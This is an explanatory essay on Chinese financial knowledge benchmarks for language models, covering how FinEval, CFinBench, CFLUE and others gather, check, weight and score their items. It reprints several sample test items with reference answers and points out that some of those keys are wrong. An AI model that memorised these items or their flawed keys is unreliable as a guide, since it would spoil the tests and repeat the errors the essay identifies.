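# Domain-specific benchmarks for large language models: the case of Chinese financial knowledge tests

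## Why test a language model on one field rather than on everything?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large amount of text and then usually train it further to follow instructions, so the same program can draft a letter or answer accountancy exam questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that together measure some ability of a model. Its builders cannot directly observe an ability such as knowledge of corporate finance, so they choose tasks to stand for it, very often exam questions, and a rule that turns the model's output into a number. Each question or task, with its reference answer or marking guide, is called an item. A domain benchmark covers one professional field, such as finance, medicine or law.

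Nie, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CFinBench*, print an item on dividends from their Chinese financial test. Slightly shortened, it runs:

Which dividend policy keeps dividends in a fixed proportion to profits?

- A. Fixed payout ratio
- B. Residual dividend
- C. Low regular dividend plus extras
- D. Fixed dividend

The reference answer is A. A model scores one for choosing A and zero for any other letter. The usual summary measure is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Random guessing among four options averages 25%, which serves as the baseline. Anyone who has taken a corporate finance course should find this item easy. A correct answer is good evidence that the model can match a textbook term to its definition, but much weaker evidence that it could advise a board on what to pay shareholders.

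### Prompts and agents

The score also depends on the prompt, the text given to the model. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains the question but no worked examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt starts with a few solved questions, often five. With chain-of-thought prompting, the tester has the model write out its reasoning before answering.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test whose format later exam-style tests copied. The prompt starts with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved questions and the new question, and ends with the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 37.7% without solved questions in the prompt and 43.9% with them.

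Including examples in the prompt does not always improve a model's score. In 2023, Huang, Bai and colleagues tested models on *C-EVAL*, a collection of Chinese exam questions, and found that five examples lowered the score of the Chinese model GLM-130B from 44.0% to 40.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting barely changed GPT-4's average, but it raised the model's college physics score from 50.6% to 60.2% and lowered its score on the accountants' exam from 64.6% to 61.9%. They explain that many exam subjects require recall more than reasoning, so extra steps can do harm. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the testers used the same prompting method.

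Some newer benchmarks include tasks for an agent, a language model that works through several steps and uses tools such as search, databases or spreadsheets. The enlarged version of FinEval, a Chinese financial benchmark (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2023), has 616 such items. In one, the model reads a description of a software library for market data and explains how it would fetch the monthly trading volumes of Netflix and Disney. The model answers in writing, so an item like this measures planning more than execution.

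### The general exams and their gaps

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources. Hendrycks and colleagues built it because models were reaching human scores on older language tests within about a year of the tests' release. They estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 90%, far above GPT-3. C-Eval is the Chinese counterpart, with 13,948 questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional exams. When it came out, GPT-4 was the only model to score above 60%. Those models are now several generations old, and the two benchmarks matter here mainly as templates for later ones.

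MMLU, a general benchmark, is of little use to a bank. It has tasks in professional accounting, econometrics and high-school economics, but none named finance. Its sample accounting question is about the US federal penalty for underpaid estimated tax. Even perfect answers to such questions would not show whether a model understands Chinese tax.

C-Eval partly fills this gap. Huang and colleagues argue that even good translations of English tests are not enough, because those tests favour knowledge specific to the countries that produce them. C-Eval therefore includes Chinese law and the exams for accountants and tax accountants. The two accountancy exams and college economics supply 1,551 items, about 11% of the total, but there are no separate subjects for securities, banking, insurance or funds.

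Both collections also contain only multiple-choice questions. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred these because free text is hard to mark. Neither collection therefore requires a model to summarise a research report or write a risk warning, which is closer to what a financial firm would want from it.

An average can also hide large differences between subjects. GPT-4 averaged 66.4% zero-shot on C-Eval, but scored 88.0% in middle-school biology and 56.0% on the tax accountants' exam. Some of that gap may only mean that the tax exam is harder. Still, a firm that looked only at the average would have overestimated GPT-4's score on Chinese tax by about ten points.

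### What a Chinese financial test adds

The correct answer to many financial questions depends on the country. China has its own accounting standards and its own tax, company and securities laws. One item in CFinBench concerns a company that has only five of the nine directors its articles call for. The correct option is to hold an extraordinary shareholders' meeting within two months; a wrong option allows one month. Another item includes the statement that a commercial bank must demand security even from a borrower with excellent credit, which is a misreading of Chinese banking law according to the reference answer. General financial knowledge is not enough to answer either question. The marking criteria in *SuperCLUE-Fin* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) state that where China and other countries read a rule differently, "the Chinese interpretation should be the only standard".

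A second reason to test on a field such as finance is that it has licensing exams. Exam papers come with answers, which is convenient, and they follow a syllabus that people outside machine learning have already judged to be what a practitioner should know. Nie and colleagues cover eight qualifications, including those for securities, futures, funds, insurance, banking and certified public accountancy. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CFLUE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on mock papers for 15 types of exam.

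Vocabulary is another reason. *CFBenchmark* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) has models sort Chinese financial news by event, and its labels include "ST", a listing on the New Third Board and mixed-ownership reform. The first is a warning that Chinese exchanges attach to the shares of troubled companies, the second refers to a market for smaller firms, and the third means bringing private capital into state-owned ones. A literal translation gives an English reader little idea of what these terms imply for a shareholder. Lei and colleagues also point out that ordinary sentiment analysis treats news of job cuts as negative, while investors usually welcome the lower costs. This is a sound reason for a financial test, though it applies outside China too.

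The last reason is that mistakes in finance can be expensive. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes finance as a high-stakes domain in which a small numerical error can lead to large losses. According to figures it cites, 43% of the finance summaries in Google's AI Overview were inaccurate or misleading. The figures deserve some caution because they appear in a passage recommending the group's own FinGPT tools, but few people in finance would dispute the general point. An exam score may not reflect this risk, though, because accuracy gives an error in economic history the same weight as a misstatement of a legal duty, and only the second is likely to lose a client money or end an adviser's career.

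### Could a general test do the job?

Strong general models may make separate field tests redundant. If one broad ability drives scores on every exam, the model that leads in physics and history will also lead in securities regulation, and a financial test will add expense but no new information.

Several results seem to favour this view. GPT-4 Turbo, a general American model, earned the top grade on SuperCLUE-Fin. Guo and colleagues found that general models mostly outperformed finance-tuned ones, which are general models trained further on financial text or tasks. *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* (2024), which introduces a test built from Chinese accountancy and international investment exams, reports that finance-tuned models fell short of the expected gains. But these findings concern how to build a model for finance, and researchers obtained them by running financial tests.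 They do not settle whether a model's general score predicts its financial one.

C-Eval's subject scores allow a rough check of whether a general ranking also holds in finance. Huang and colleagues break down the zero-shot results of four models by subject. The overall order is GPT-4, ChatGPT, GLM-130B and Claude-instant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT also come first and second on the accountants' exam, the tax accountants' exam and college economics, though GLM-130B and Claude-instant swap places on the last two subjects. On the tour guides' exam, GLM-130B beats ChatGPT by almost ten points. The general ranking therefore matched the results fairly well on the subjects nearest to finance, while local knowledge changed the order elsewhere. However, four models are very few, and GPT-4 was more than 15 points ahead of the next one, so almost any test would have put it first.

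Zhu and colleagues argue that models that perform similarly on general tasks differ on field-specific ones. This is more a motive for their work than a finding, but one of their results gives it some support. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo led clearly on the exam questions in their benchmark, CFLUE, but the lead shrank on its applied tasks, such as classifying news or extracting events, and smaller models built for Chinese did better on some of these. General tests may best predict the exam-knowledge part of a financial benchmark.

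To settle the matter, someone would have to give a financial test with fresh questions to a few dozen current models with nearly equal general scores. The general scores must be close because wide gaps in general ability will show up on any exam. If the models' financial scores then differ by no more than the noise, the financial exam is redundant as a way of choosing between them. The exam is useful for that purpose if some models are reliably better on Chinese securities rules than their general scores imply, and the advantage reappears when they do actual work.

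Even if general and field scores were perfectly correlated, a field test would still be useful for measuring how often a model makes mistakes in that field. Lin and colleagues distinguish benchmarking, which ranks models against each other, from evaluation, which determines whether a system meets tailored expectations. A general score could rank ten models correctly without showing a compliance officer whether the best one gets insurance rules wrong one time in fifty or one time in five.

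### The tests and their builders

The English tests came first. FinQA (2021) has 8,281 question-and-answer pairs that require numerical reasoning, and FLUE (2022) combines five language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news. *CFGPT* (2023), a paper on a Chinese finance-tuned model, identifies BBT-CFLEB as the first Chinese financial benchmark. The BBT-Fin project released it in February 2023 with six language tasks, including summarisation and news classification. Exam-style tests followed within months. FinEval appeared in August 2023 with 4,661 four-option questions in 34 subjects, and FinanceIQ in September with 7,173 in 36. CFBenchmark, released that November, again tested language tasks, but with longer texts. In 2024, SuperCLUE-Fin replaced fixed options with open questions, mostly over several turns of conversation, while CFLUE combined about 38,000 exam questions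 with 16,000 applied tasks and CFinBench included 99,100 exam questions. FinEval has since grown to 8,351 items, with new parts on industry practice, security and agents.

Developers tend to justify each new test by the faults of earlier ones. Nie and colleagues find FinEval too small, Zhu and colleagues say the same of FinEval and FinanceIQ, and Guo and colleagues reply that CFLUE leaves out security and agents. The complaint about size holds mainly for comparing models subject by subject. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error on FinEval's 4,661 questions is about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes, but it rises to nearly four points within a single subject, which has some 137 questions on average. More questions of the same kind would make scores more precise but would not widen the range of abilities tested.

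Most of these projects are collaborations between universities and companies. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics leads FinEval, with co-authors from Ping An Technology, Tencent and a laboratory of the bank HSBC. Tongji University developed CFBenchmark. Huawei built CFinBench with its finance department, and Alibaba built CFLUE with Soochow University. FinanceIQ comes from Du Xiaoman, a financial technology firm that also makes the XuanYuan family of finance-tuned models.

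The organizations that build these tests presumably have different motives. A university gets publications and a benchmark that other researchers will cite. A technology firm can measure its own models and show them off in public, and a financial firm can compare suppliers on material close to its business. Building a benchmark can also bring influence over what counts as good. Lin and colleagues, whose group works with more than 20 financial technology companies, say they want to promote "a de facto standard in the financial services industry".

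Developers who test their own models on a benchmark they built have a conflict of interest. Lei and colleagues tested 22 well-known models on CFBenchmark and then reported better results for CFGPT, a model from their own university. Alibaba had the same conflict of interest with CFLUE, but Zhu and colleagues found that its finance-tuned model, Tongyi-Finance, was among those that did poorly on the benchmark's zero-shot questions.

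## How is a Chinese financial knowledge test put together?

FinEval began in 2023 with 4,661 exam questions. These are now the academic part of a larger version, which Guo and colleagues published in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The larger version adds 1,434 items on financial industry tasks, 1,640 on security and 616 for agents, for a total of 8,351.

### Drawing up the subject list

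A builder first has to decide what counts as financial knowledge. Guo and colleagues settled this with a list of university courses and professional exams in four groups:

- Finance: ten subjects, such as insurance, investments and central banking (1,265 questions)
- Economy: seven subjects, such as microeconomics and public finance (874)
- Accounting: ten subjects, such as auditing and tax law (1,180)
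- Certificate: seven professional exams, for actuaries, certified accountants, management accountants and people who work in funds, futures, banking or securities (1,342)

The list of subjects determines what the final score measures. It includes political economy, with 104 questions, presumably because Chinese universities teach it to economics students. In one question, the model must work out the monopoly profit of a car monopoly under capitalism. This is of little use to a bank that wants help with loan files, but the question counts as much as one on tax law. Money laundering, which worries every bank, has no subject of its own, though it may come up in the banking exam.

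The subjects also differ in size. The team handled roughly 100 questions for each, but the banking exam ended up with 420 and advanced financial accounting with 77. The banking exam is probably larger because practice papers for a popular licensing exam are easy to find. The leaderboard on *The FinEval Dataset*, the download page for the exam questions, averages over subjects rather than questions. This keeps the banking exam from dominating the average, but it gives each advanced accounting question more than five times the weight of a banking question.

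### Finding the questions

Guo and colleagues took most of the academic questions from mock exams they found through public channels. Others came from printed exercise books of leading Chinese universities, which students had shared openly, and a few came from printed mock papers. The researchers preferred such material partly because it is hard to scrape from the web and is therefore less likely to be in a model's training data.

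Exam questions are cheap, because the builder pays mainly for transcription and checking, and a computer can do the marking. The drawback is that examiners can ask only what has one defensible answer after a few lines of facts. An actuarial item that the team prints on its project page, *Welcome to FinEval*, is typical. In translation:

Mr Zhang gives up a job that pays 1,000 yuan a month and withdraws 100,000 yuan of savings, which earn 1% a month, to start his own firm. Ignoring business risk, what is his monthly opportunity cost?

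- A. 2,000 yuan
- B. 10,000 yuan
- C. 1,000 yuan
- D. 101,000 yuan

The answer is A: he loses 1,000 yuan of salary and 1,000 yuan of interest. A candidate who forgets one of the two would choose C, and one who treats the savings themselves as a cost would choose D. This is a decent test of the concept, but an adviser to someone in Mr Zhang's position would mostly want to know whether the firm is likely to make money, and the words "ignoring business risk" exclude that from the question. The item also shows that a subject label is weak evidence of difficulty. Guo and colleagues single out the actuarial exams as needing very advanced reasoning, but this question belongs in an introductory economics course.

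No exam board sets questions on tasks such as writing a sales script, so for the industry part the team scraped financial websites and had GPT-4 generate further material. Six of the ten tasks, with 741 items, have answers of a word or a phrase. One item uses a news report stating that China North Vehicle, a wholly owned subsidiary of the listed company North International, plans to sign purchase contracts worth 42.4 million yuan. The model must name the party to the event, and the reference answer is North International. The contracting party is the subsidiary, so the item seems to follow a convention of tagging the listed company. A model that read the report literally and named the subsidiary would lose the mark.

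The other four tasks, with 693 items, require longer text: summaries, customer profiles, sales scripts and investment advice. In one item, an investor with a large bond holding asks how to adjust it while interest rates are moving a lot. The reference answer has four points: choose bonds to suit the trend in rates, adjust the holding period, spread the maturities and watch the economic data. It has no serious errors, but it would suit almost any investor at any time. A human adviser would first find out when the client needs the money. According to the project page, GPT-4 generated the open-ended items and people then screened them. This is a quick way to produce items where no exam exists, but the reference answers then reflect what one American model tends to write. Guo and colleagues went on to test several models, including GPT-4o, a later model from the same company.

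For the security section, the team adapted items from SecEval, a 2023 benchmark of cybersecurity knowledge. The largest of the 11 topics are penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weak points (432 items), and web security (306). The others, such as cryptography and malware, have about 100 each. None of the topic names is specific to finance, but one printed item has a financial setting. The model plays the assistant of a financial firm, and a user asks whether the firm has a customer with a particular identity number. In the reference answer, the model declines, citing lack of access and privacy law. Borrowing from SecEval gave the team a large section with little work, but a high score in it is mostly evidence of general computer security knowledge and only weak evidence that a model can recognise fraud or insider dealing.

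The agent part has seven tasks of 60 to 100 items each. They cover planning, step-by-step reasoning, answering questions from retrieved text and from several documents, holding long conversations, and choosing and calling software functions. One item describes an app with functions for stock news, market trends, prices and alerts. A user wants a warning if Apple's shares fall below $150. The model should pick the alert function and supply the share code AAPL and the threshold 150.

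Other items in the agent part are ordinary exercises. One concerns a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price) and a put option (the right to sell it at that price). Both have a fixed price *K* of 48 yuan and three months to run. The share price *S* is 40, the call price *C* is 8.5 and the annual interest rate *r* is 12%. The model must find the put price *P* from a standard relation called put-call parity, where *t* is the time in years:

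C + K·e^(−rt) = P + S

So P = 8.5 + 48·e^(−0.03) − 40, or about 15.08 yuan. This is a fair test of reasoning, but the model needs no tools and gets no new information between steps, so the question can't measure everything the label "agent" implies.

### Turning source material into items

Most of the exam material came as PDF files, which eight postgraduates adapted. People checked each question and converted it into a record with separate fields for the subject, question, options and answer.

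A language model reads formulas as text, but a fraction or a summation sign often comes out of a PDF as scrambled characters. The team therefore rewrote formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that expresses mathematics in ordinary characters. The fraction 1/*n*, for example, becomes `\frac{1}{n}`. Models are trained on a great deal of LaTeX from scientific papers, so the conversion probably puts them at no disadvantage. Without it, subjects such as statistics and actuarial science would partly test how well a model can reconstruct damaged text.

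FinEval also reduces every academic question to four options with one correct answer, so scoring is uniform and blind guessing has the same expected score in every subject. Chinese qualification exams also use other formats, which Zhu and colleagues kept in CFLUE. About 60% of its questions have a single answer among up to six options, 10% are true or false, and the remaining 30% may have several correct answers. Questions with several answers are harder because a candidate has to judge each option rather than pick the most plausible one. On CFinBench, GPT-4 scored about 48% on such questions and 56% overall, even though Nie and colleagues give partial credit for incomplete answers. FinEval's uniform format therefore probably makes the exams look somewhat easier than they are.

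The way a builder reduces questions to four options can also affect their difficulty. Nie and colleagues drop questions with fewer than four options and randomly delete extra wrong options from questions with more. This can remove the one wrong option that tempts people. If Mr Zhang's question lost the 1,000 yuan option, a candidate who forgot the interest would find no matching answer and would recheck their work.

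### Checking the answers

Three checkers reviewed the items, and an item stayed in FinEval only if all three agreed. How strict this rule is in practice depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 30% of wrong reference answers. If they work independently, all three will miss the same error only 2.7% of the time. But if each reads the reference answer first and finds it plausible, their mistakes will coincide, and the figure could be much closer to 30%.

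Two of the examples that Guo and colleagues print suggest that some errors remained in the test. One is a sentiment item whose text praises a company's large stock of short dramas, its in-house editing software and its use of AI to speed up production. The reference answer is "negative", which is almost certainly a mistake because nothing in the passage supports it.

The other example is an agent item on Marxian economics. A firm invests 400,000 yuan in fixed capital and 600,000 in circulating capital, of which 400,000 goes on wages. The rate of surplus value is 100%, so the surplus value equals the wages, 400,000 yuan. The textbook rate of profit is surplus value divided by total capital, which is 40% here. The reference solution wrongly adds another 400,000 yuan for a supposed appreciation of the fixed capital to get 80%. GPT-4o correctly answered 40%, but Guo and colleagues present this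 as an example of a logical reasoning error.

The two bad items among the printed examples don't give an error rate for all 8,351 questions, because nobody chose the examples at random. Both come from the newer parts of the test, and the exam questions, which already had answer keys, may well have fewer errors. But even a small share of wrong keys matters near the top of the scale. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 97%, and one strong model may have a small lead over another only because it repeats the test's mistakes more often.

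Requiring unanimity also has a drawback when it works as intended, because it removes questions on which competent people disagree, such as how much of a retired client's savings should be in shares. Advisers spend a good part of their day on such questions, and a model may do much worse on them than on the questions that remain.

### Dividing the items

The team randomly divided the academic questions in each subject, 4,661 in total, into three sets. The example set has five questions per subject, 170 in all, with written explanations, for use in few-shot prompts. Developers can use the validation set of 1,151 questions to try out settings while they build a model. The test set has 3,340 questions and is used for the final score.

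The question about the car monopoly comes with an explanation of its answer. The firm makes and sells 100 cars at 100,000 yuan each, for 10 million yuan in total. Its costs are 5 million, and the average profit of 20% on those costs is 1 million, which leaves a monopoly profit of 4 million. The team wrote the explanations by checking generated drafts against textbooks and correcting them by hand.

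The answers to the example and validation sets are public, but the team withheld the test answers and had developers email their models' responses for marking. This makes it harder to train a model on the test answers. It also prevents outsiders from checking them, so a mistake like the 80% profit rate could go unnoticed in the test set for years.

For the 2025 results, Guo and colleagues drew 20% of the items as the test set, which gives roughly 930 academic questions, or about 27 per subject. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points across all academic questions and nearly nine points within one subject. The precision of a published score depends on how many items the testers used, so the large totals in a benchmark's title or abstract can be misleading.

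### CFinBench: a career in exam questions

CFinBench has 99,100 items in 43 categories, about 12 times as many items as FinEval. Nie and colleagues arranged it to follow the career of a Chinese finance professional, with questions on 11 academic subjects (9,106 items), eight qualifications (29,388), 13 job titles (42,045) and 11 categories of law (18,561).

The plan is easy for an employer to understand, and it gives law far more room than FinEval does. The job category, "Financial Practice", is less practical than its name suggests, because its items are closed questions of the same types as the rest. In one item for junior economists, the test-taker sees a bank's end-of-day cash and reserve balances and must pick the dealings with other banks that reduced its available funds. The correct choices, which don't depend on the balances, are the interest it paid to those banks and the money its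 parent bank moved out. A good score in this category is useful evidence that a model could pass the exam for the job title, but it doesn't show that the model could do the job.

Nie and colleagues have described their sources in two ways. In 2024 they named public mock exams as the main source and added that some questions came from internal exams in the finance departments of Chinese companies. The version published in 2025 lists mock exams, books on economics and law, company announcements and reports, and financial news. The list no longer includes the internal exams, although the total is still 99,100 questions. This matters because models would be least likely to have seen questions from private exams.

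At this scale, software did much of the cleaning. It removed stray text in other languages and garbled lines. It then used MinHash, a method that compares short fingerprints of texts, to find near-duplicates within the collection and in other public benchmarks, including FinEval and FinanceIQ. GPT-4 then reworded questions, partly to make them harder to recognise from training data. In the question about the company with too few directors, the option to hold a shareholders' meeting by 25 June 2015 was changed to "within two months" of 25 April, and the correct option moved from A to D. GPT-4 also turned some four-option questions into true-or-false statements, which were scarce.

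Rewording can change the meaning of a question, especially in law, where the answer may depend on a date or the word "must". More than ten people with a financial background therefore checked the reworded questions in three rounds, the first of which took about two months. Nie and colleagues imply that GPT-4 reworded most of the collection. If it reworded all of it, ten people working 40 days in the first round would each have had to check about 250 questions a day. That is about one every two minutes, which is enough time to spot an obvious mistake but hardly enough to look up a provision of tax law.

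### CFLUE: exams beside language tasks

Zhu and colleagues combined 38,636 exam questions with 16,522 language tasks. They took the exam questions only from PDF and Word files, since text on ordinary web pages is more likely to end up in training data. They also had GPT-4 reword the questions. Each question has a short explanation by a professional, so a tester can check the model's answer and compare its reasoning with a human's.

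The language tasks come from older research competitions, private data from financial firms, and financial websites. The builders used only website material published in 2023. There are 3,312 items on classification, 3,000 on translation, 3,500 on extracting facts and relations, 2,710 on reading comprehension and 4,000 on writing. For 500 of the writing items, the builders obtained recordings of meetings at brokerage firms, transcribed them with software and had professionals write the summaries. This process is expensive, and it produces tasks much closer to the job of an analyst's assistant than any exam question is.

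For the reading items, experts wrote questions about finance, and a search program picked the most relevant document for each from a collection of 90,000. Sometimes the document did not contain the answer, so the reference answer is a fixed sentence stating that the information provided is not enough. These items test whether a model will indicate when information is missing, which four-option exams cannot do because they reward a guess over a blank. This matters in a financial firm, where inventing a missing figure may do more harm than leaving it out.

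Cost also limited the size of CFLUE's test set. Zhu and colleagues put 80% of the exam questions into a training set and only 3,864 into the test set. They explain that they could have made the test set eight times as large, but the fees for running OpenAI's models on it would have been too high.

### FinanceIQ and a test for one trade

FinanceIQ is the test most similar to the original FinEval. Each of its 7,173 questions has a single correct answer, but its ten main categories are based on occupations, such as economist, securities professional and actuary, while FinEval is organized mostly by university course.

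*Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language Model…* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents CUFEInse, a test that, unlike the broad collections, covers only insurance. It has 14,430 items: 5,254 on insurance theory, 4,448 on the business itself, 1,331 on safety and compliance, 2,081 agent tasks and 1,316 on logical rigour, which includes calculating benefits and reading policy clauses.

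Teachers at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing worked with insurers and technology firms to identify 26 common problems in the insurance business, such as pricing and disputed claims. They then wrote questions to match the discipline's syllabus. Academics and practitioners reviewed the questions independently, and a team that studies regulation checked the sensitive ones against current rules. Writing new questions takes more work than borrowing them from existing exams, but it lets the builders ask about things that no exam covers, such as whether a piece of sales copy breaks the rules.

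The five parts count equally towards the total, whatever their size, so one item on logical rigour has about four times the weight of one on theory. In FinEval, the weights roughly follow the item counts, and the academic questions make up more than half of the overall score. Equal weights prevent a model from reaching a high total on textbook knowledge alone. But they reflect the builders' judgement, and an insurer that wants a model only for handling claims would learn more from the separate scores.

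CUFEInse's narrow scope allows more detailed results. Most of the 11 models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored below 40 out of 100 on actuarial questions. GPT-4o got about 30, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86. FinEval has 144 questions from the actuarial exam and 113 on insurance, but the 2025 test set has about 27 per subject, so only very large differences would be noticeable. However, CUFEInse doesn't help a securities firm, and a financial group with several businesses would need a similar test for each.

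| Benchmark | Items | Organising idea | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinEval (2025) | 8,351 | University subjects and licences, plus industry, security and agent tasks | Mock exams, textbooks, financial websites, GPT-4, SecEval |
| FinanceIQ | 7,173 | Occupations | Exam-style questions |
| CFLUE | 38,636 exam questions and 16,522 language tasks | Knowledge beside application | Mock exams, research competitions, firms' data, websites |
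| CFinBench | 99,100 | A practitioner's career | Mainly mock exams |
| CUFEInse | 14,430 | One trade, insurance | Questions by university teachers |

### Making a test harder

A test on which every model scores 95% is of little use for choosing between them, so builders care about difficulty. Nie and colleagues ran seven models on FinEval and on their own test, CFinBench, and the models scored much lower on CFinBench. Yi1.5-34B, a Chinese model, got 60% on CFinBench and 87% on FinEval, while GPT-4 got 55% and 69%. Nie and colleagues conclude that CFinBench is harder and distinguishes better between models.

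The scores support the first claim, but the cause is unclear. Possible causes are that CFinBench includes questions with several correct answers, that its wording is new, and that some models may have seen FinEval's public questions in training. The second claim needs a qualification. The best and worst of the seven models are about 25 points apart on FinEval but only 17 on CFinBench, so the harder test narrows the gap between them. CFinBench can still separate models more reliably because of its size rather than its difficulty, since a test set of nearly 80,000 questions leaves very little noise in the scores.

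Builders who want lower scores can use difficulty filtering, which means running one or more current models on the draft items and removing the ones they answer correctly. Guo and colleagues judged difficulty by hand instead. Filtering by model is faster and guarantees a hard test, but it has side effects.

Suppose a draft test has 1,000 four-option questions. Model A reliably answers 600 correctly and picks at random on the other 400, getting 100 of those right by chance, so it scores 70%. The builder then removes the 700 questions it got right. Model A scores zero on the remaining 300, although the model is unchanged. If it is retested with new random guesses, it will score about 25%, which a careless reader would mistake for progress.

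Suppose model B also scored 70% on the draft but has different gaps in its knowledge. If its mistakes are unrelated to model A's, it will still score about 70% on the remaining questions. Two equally good models then get very different scores because one of them served as the filter. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the distortion would be smaller in practice, but in the same direction. It would also affect close relatives of model A, such as later versions trained on similar data. Builders can reduce the effect by using several models from different companies and removing only the questions that all of them get right, which also makes the scores fall less.

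Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong reference answer. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 draft questions have one. A competent model will usually disagree with the key on these, so the filter keeps nearly all of them, and their share rises from 2% of the draft to almost 7% of the finished test. FinEval's item on the profit rate would have survived a filter based on GPT-4o because GPT-4o answered it correctly and was marked wrong. A builder who filters by model therefore needs a second expert review afterwards, focused on the questions that every model "fails".

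Finally, a score on the filtered test no longer estimates how often a model gets the syllabus wrong. A model that scores 40% might still pass the real exam comfortably, and nobody can compare the 40% with the pass mark, because human candidates took the unfiltered exam. To make that comparison, the builder would have to give the remaining questions to people too, since they were never a fair sample of what people find hard. The test can also become dated, because questions that the filter models got wrong in 2024 may be easy for models in 2026.

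Another option is to write items that are difficult for a known reason. FinEval's project page now lists more than 26,000 items, including a part on financial rigour. In one of its items, an investor puts 50,000 yuan into a bond fund and earns 150 yuan in 30 days, and the model must give the annualised return. The correct answer is 150/50,000 × 365/30, or 3.65%, but the accompanying text mentions the fund's annualised return of 3.74% over three years. A model that copies that figure fails, and the builder knows why without first testing other models on the question.

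## How are answers turned into a score, and how far can the score be trusted?

Guo and colleagues score FinEval's four-option questions by accuracy, its industry tasks by ROUGE-L (a measure of shared words), and its agent tasks by marks from GPT-4o. The published total is a weighted average of all three.

### Accuracy and guessing

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, got 73.9% of the academic questions right, the best zero-shot result of the 19 models. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. It gets a quarter of the rest right, so its score is *s* = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

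k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

After correction, Claude's score falls from 73.9% to 65.2%, and the score of DISC-FinLLM, a finance-tuned model from Fudan University, falls from 39.1% to 18.8%. Claude's raw score is less than twice DISC-FinLLM's, but its corrected score is about three and a half times as high. The score of FinGPTv3.1, another finance-tuned model, falls from 25.3% to 0.4%, so its result is no evidence that it knows any of the material.

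The correction never changes the models' ranking. It assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or guesses at random among all four options. A model that can always rule out two options and guesses between the others will score 50% on average. The formula turns that into a corrected score of 33%, even though the model guessed on every question. The corrected score is still better than the raw score for judging how far a weak model is from being useful.

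Another way to reduce the effect of lucky guesses is to ask each question several times with the options in a different order. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents CNFinBench, a Chinese financial benchmark in which a model gets the mark only if it picks the right option every time. With two orders, random guessing earns the mark once in 16 attempts instead of once in four. A model that knows 70% of the answers would score about 72%, compared with 77.5% on an ordinary test. The method also catches models that tend to favour a particular letter, but its scores can't be compared with FinEval's.

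### Shared words

ROUGE-L compares the model's answer with a reference answer. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has *L* words, the reference has *m* words and the answer has *n*, then recall is *L*/*m* and precision is *L*/*n*. The score usually combines the two with equal weight:

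ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference answer is "Sell the bond before interest rates rise", which has seven words.

- "Buy the bond before interest rates rise" shares six words with it in order, so it scores 12/14, or 86%.
- "Dispose of the bond while yields are low" shares only "the bond", so it scores 4/15, or 27%.

The first answer would lose the client money, and the second is right. The same problem occurs in Chinese, where the program counts characters or segmented words.

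ROUGE-L causes few problems when the reference is a company name or a single label, because it works almost like a check for an exact match. It works poorly on long answers. On FinEval's investment advice task, all 19 models scored between 21.5 and 24.0, and on sales scripts between 21.7 and 22.7. FinGPTv3.1, which was at chance level on the exam questions, got 22.5 for its advice, while GPT-4o got 23.7. The two are unlikely to give almost equally good advice, so ROUGE-L is probably matching mainly the stock phrases that almost any answer to such a question contains.

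These two tasks also lower the industry score, which is a plain average over ten tasks. Claude's industry score is 60.6, but it would be about 70 without the scripts and the advice. A score of 60.6 therefore does not mean that Claude gets four in ten industry tasks wrong.

### Marks from another model

Guo and colleagues chose an LLM judge for the agent tasks because the answers are long and good ones can differ a lot in wording. In one planning item, the model has to organise a forum on financial technology for 300 people, with a budget of 550,000 yuan and four months to prepare. GPT-4o marks the plan from 0 to 5, with one point each for completeness, accuracy, clear logic, practicality and innovation. It is instructed to reply with a single number and not to give five points lightly.

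The rubric has a large effect on the result. A plan that is complete, clear and original but gets the budget wrong might lose the points for accuracy and practicality and still receive 60%. A faultless but ordinary plan would get only 80% because it has no new ideas, even though an ordinary plan is what the client wants in much of finance. The prompt for planning items contains no reference answer, so GPT-4o has to rely on what it learned in training to detect mistakes.

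The obvious check is to have experts mark some of the same answers. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because two markers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 80 out of 100 answers. They both pass the same 70 and both fail the same 10, so they agree on 80%. Two markers who each passed 80% at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.38, which is poor for a marker meant to replace an expert. With the same pass rates, a kappa of 0.74 would require agreement on about 92% of the answers.

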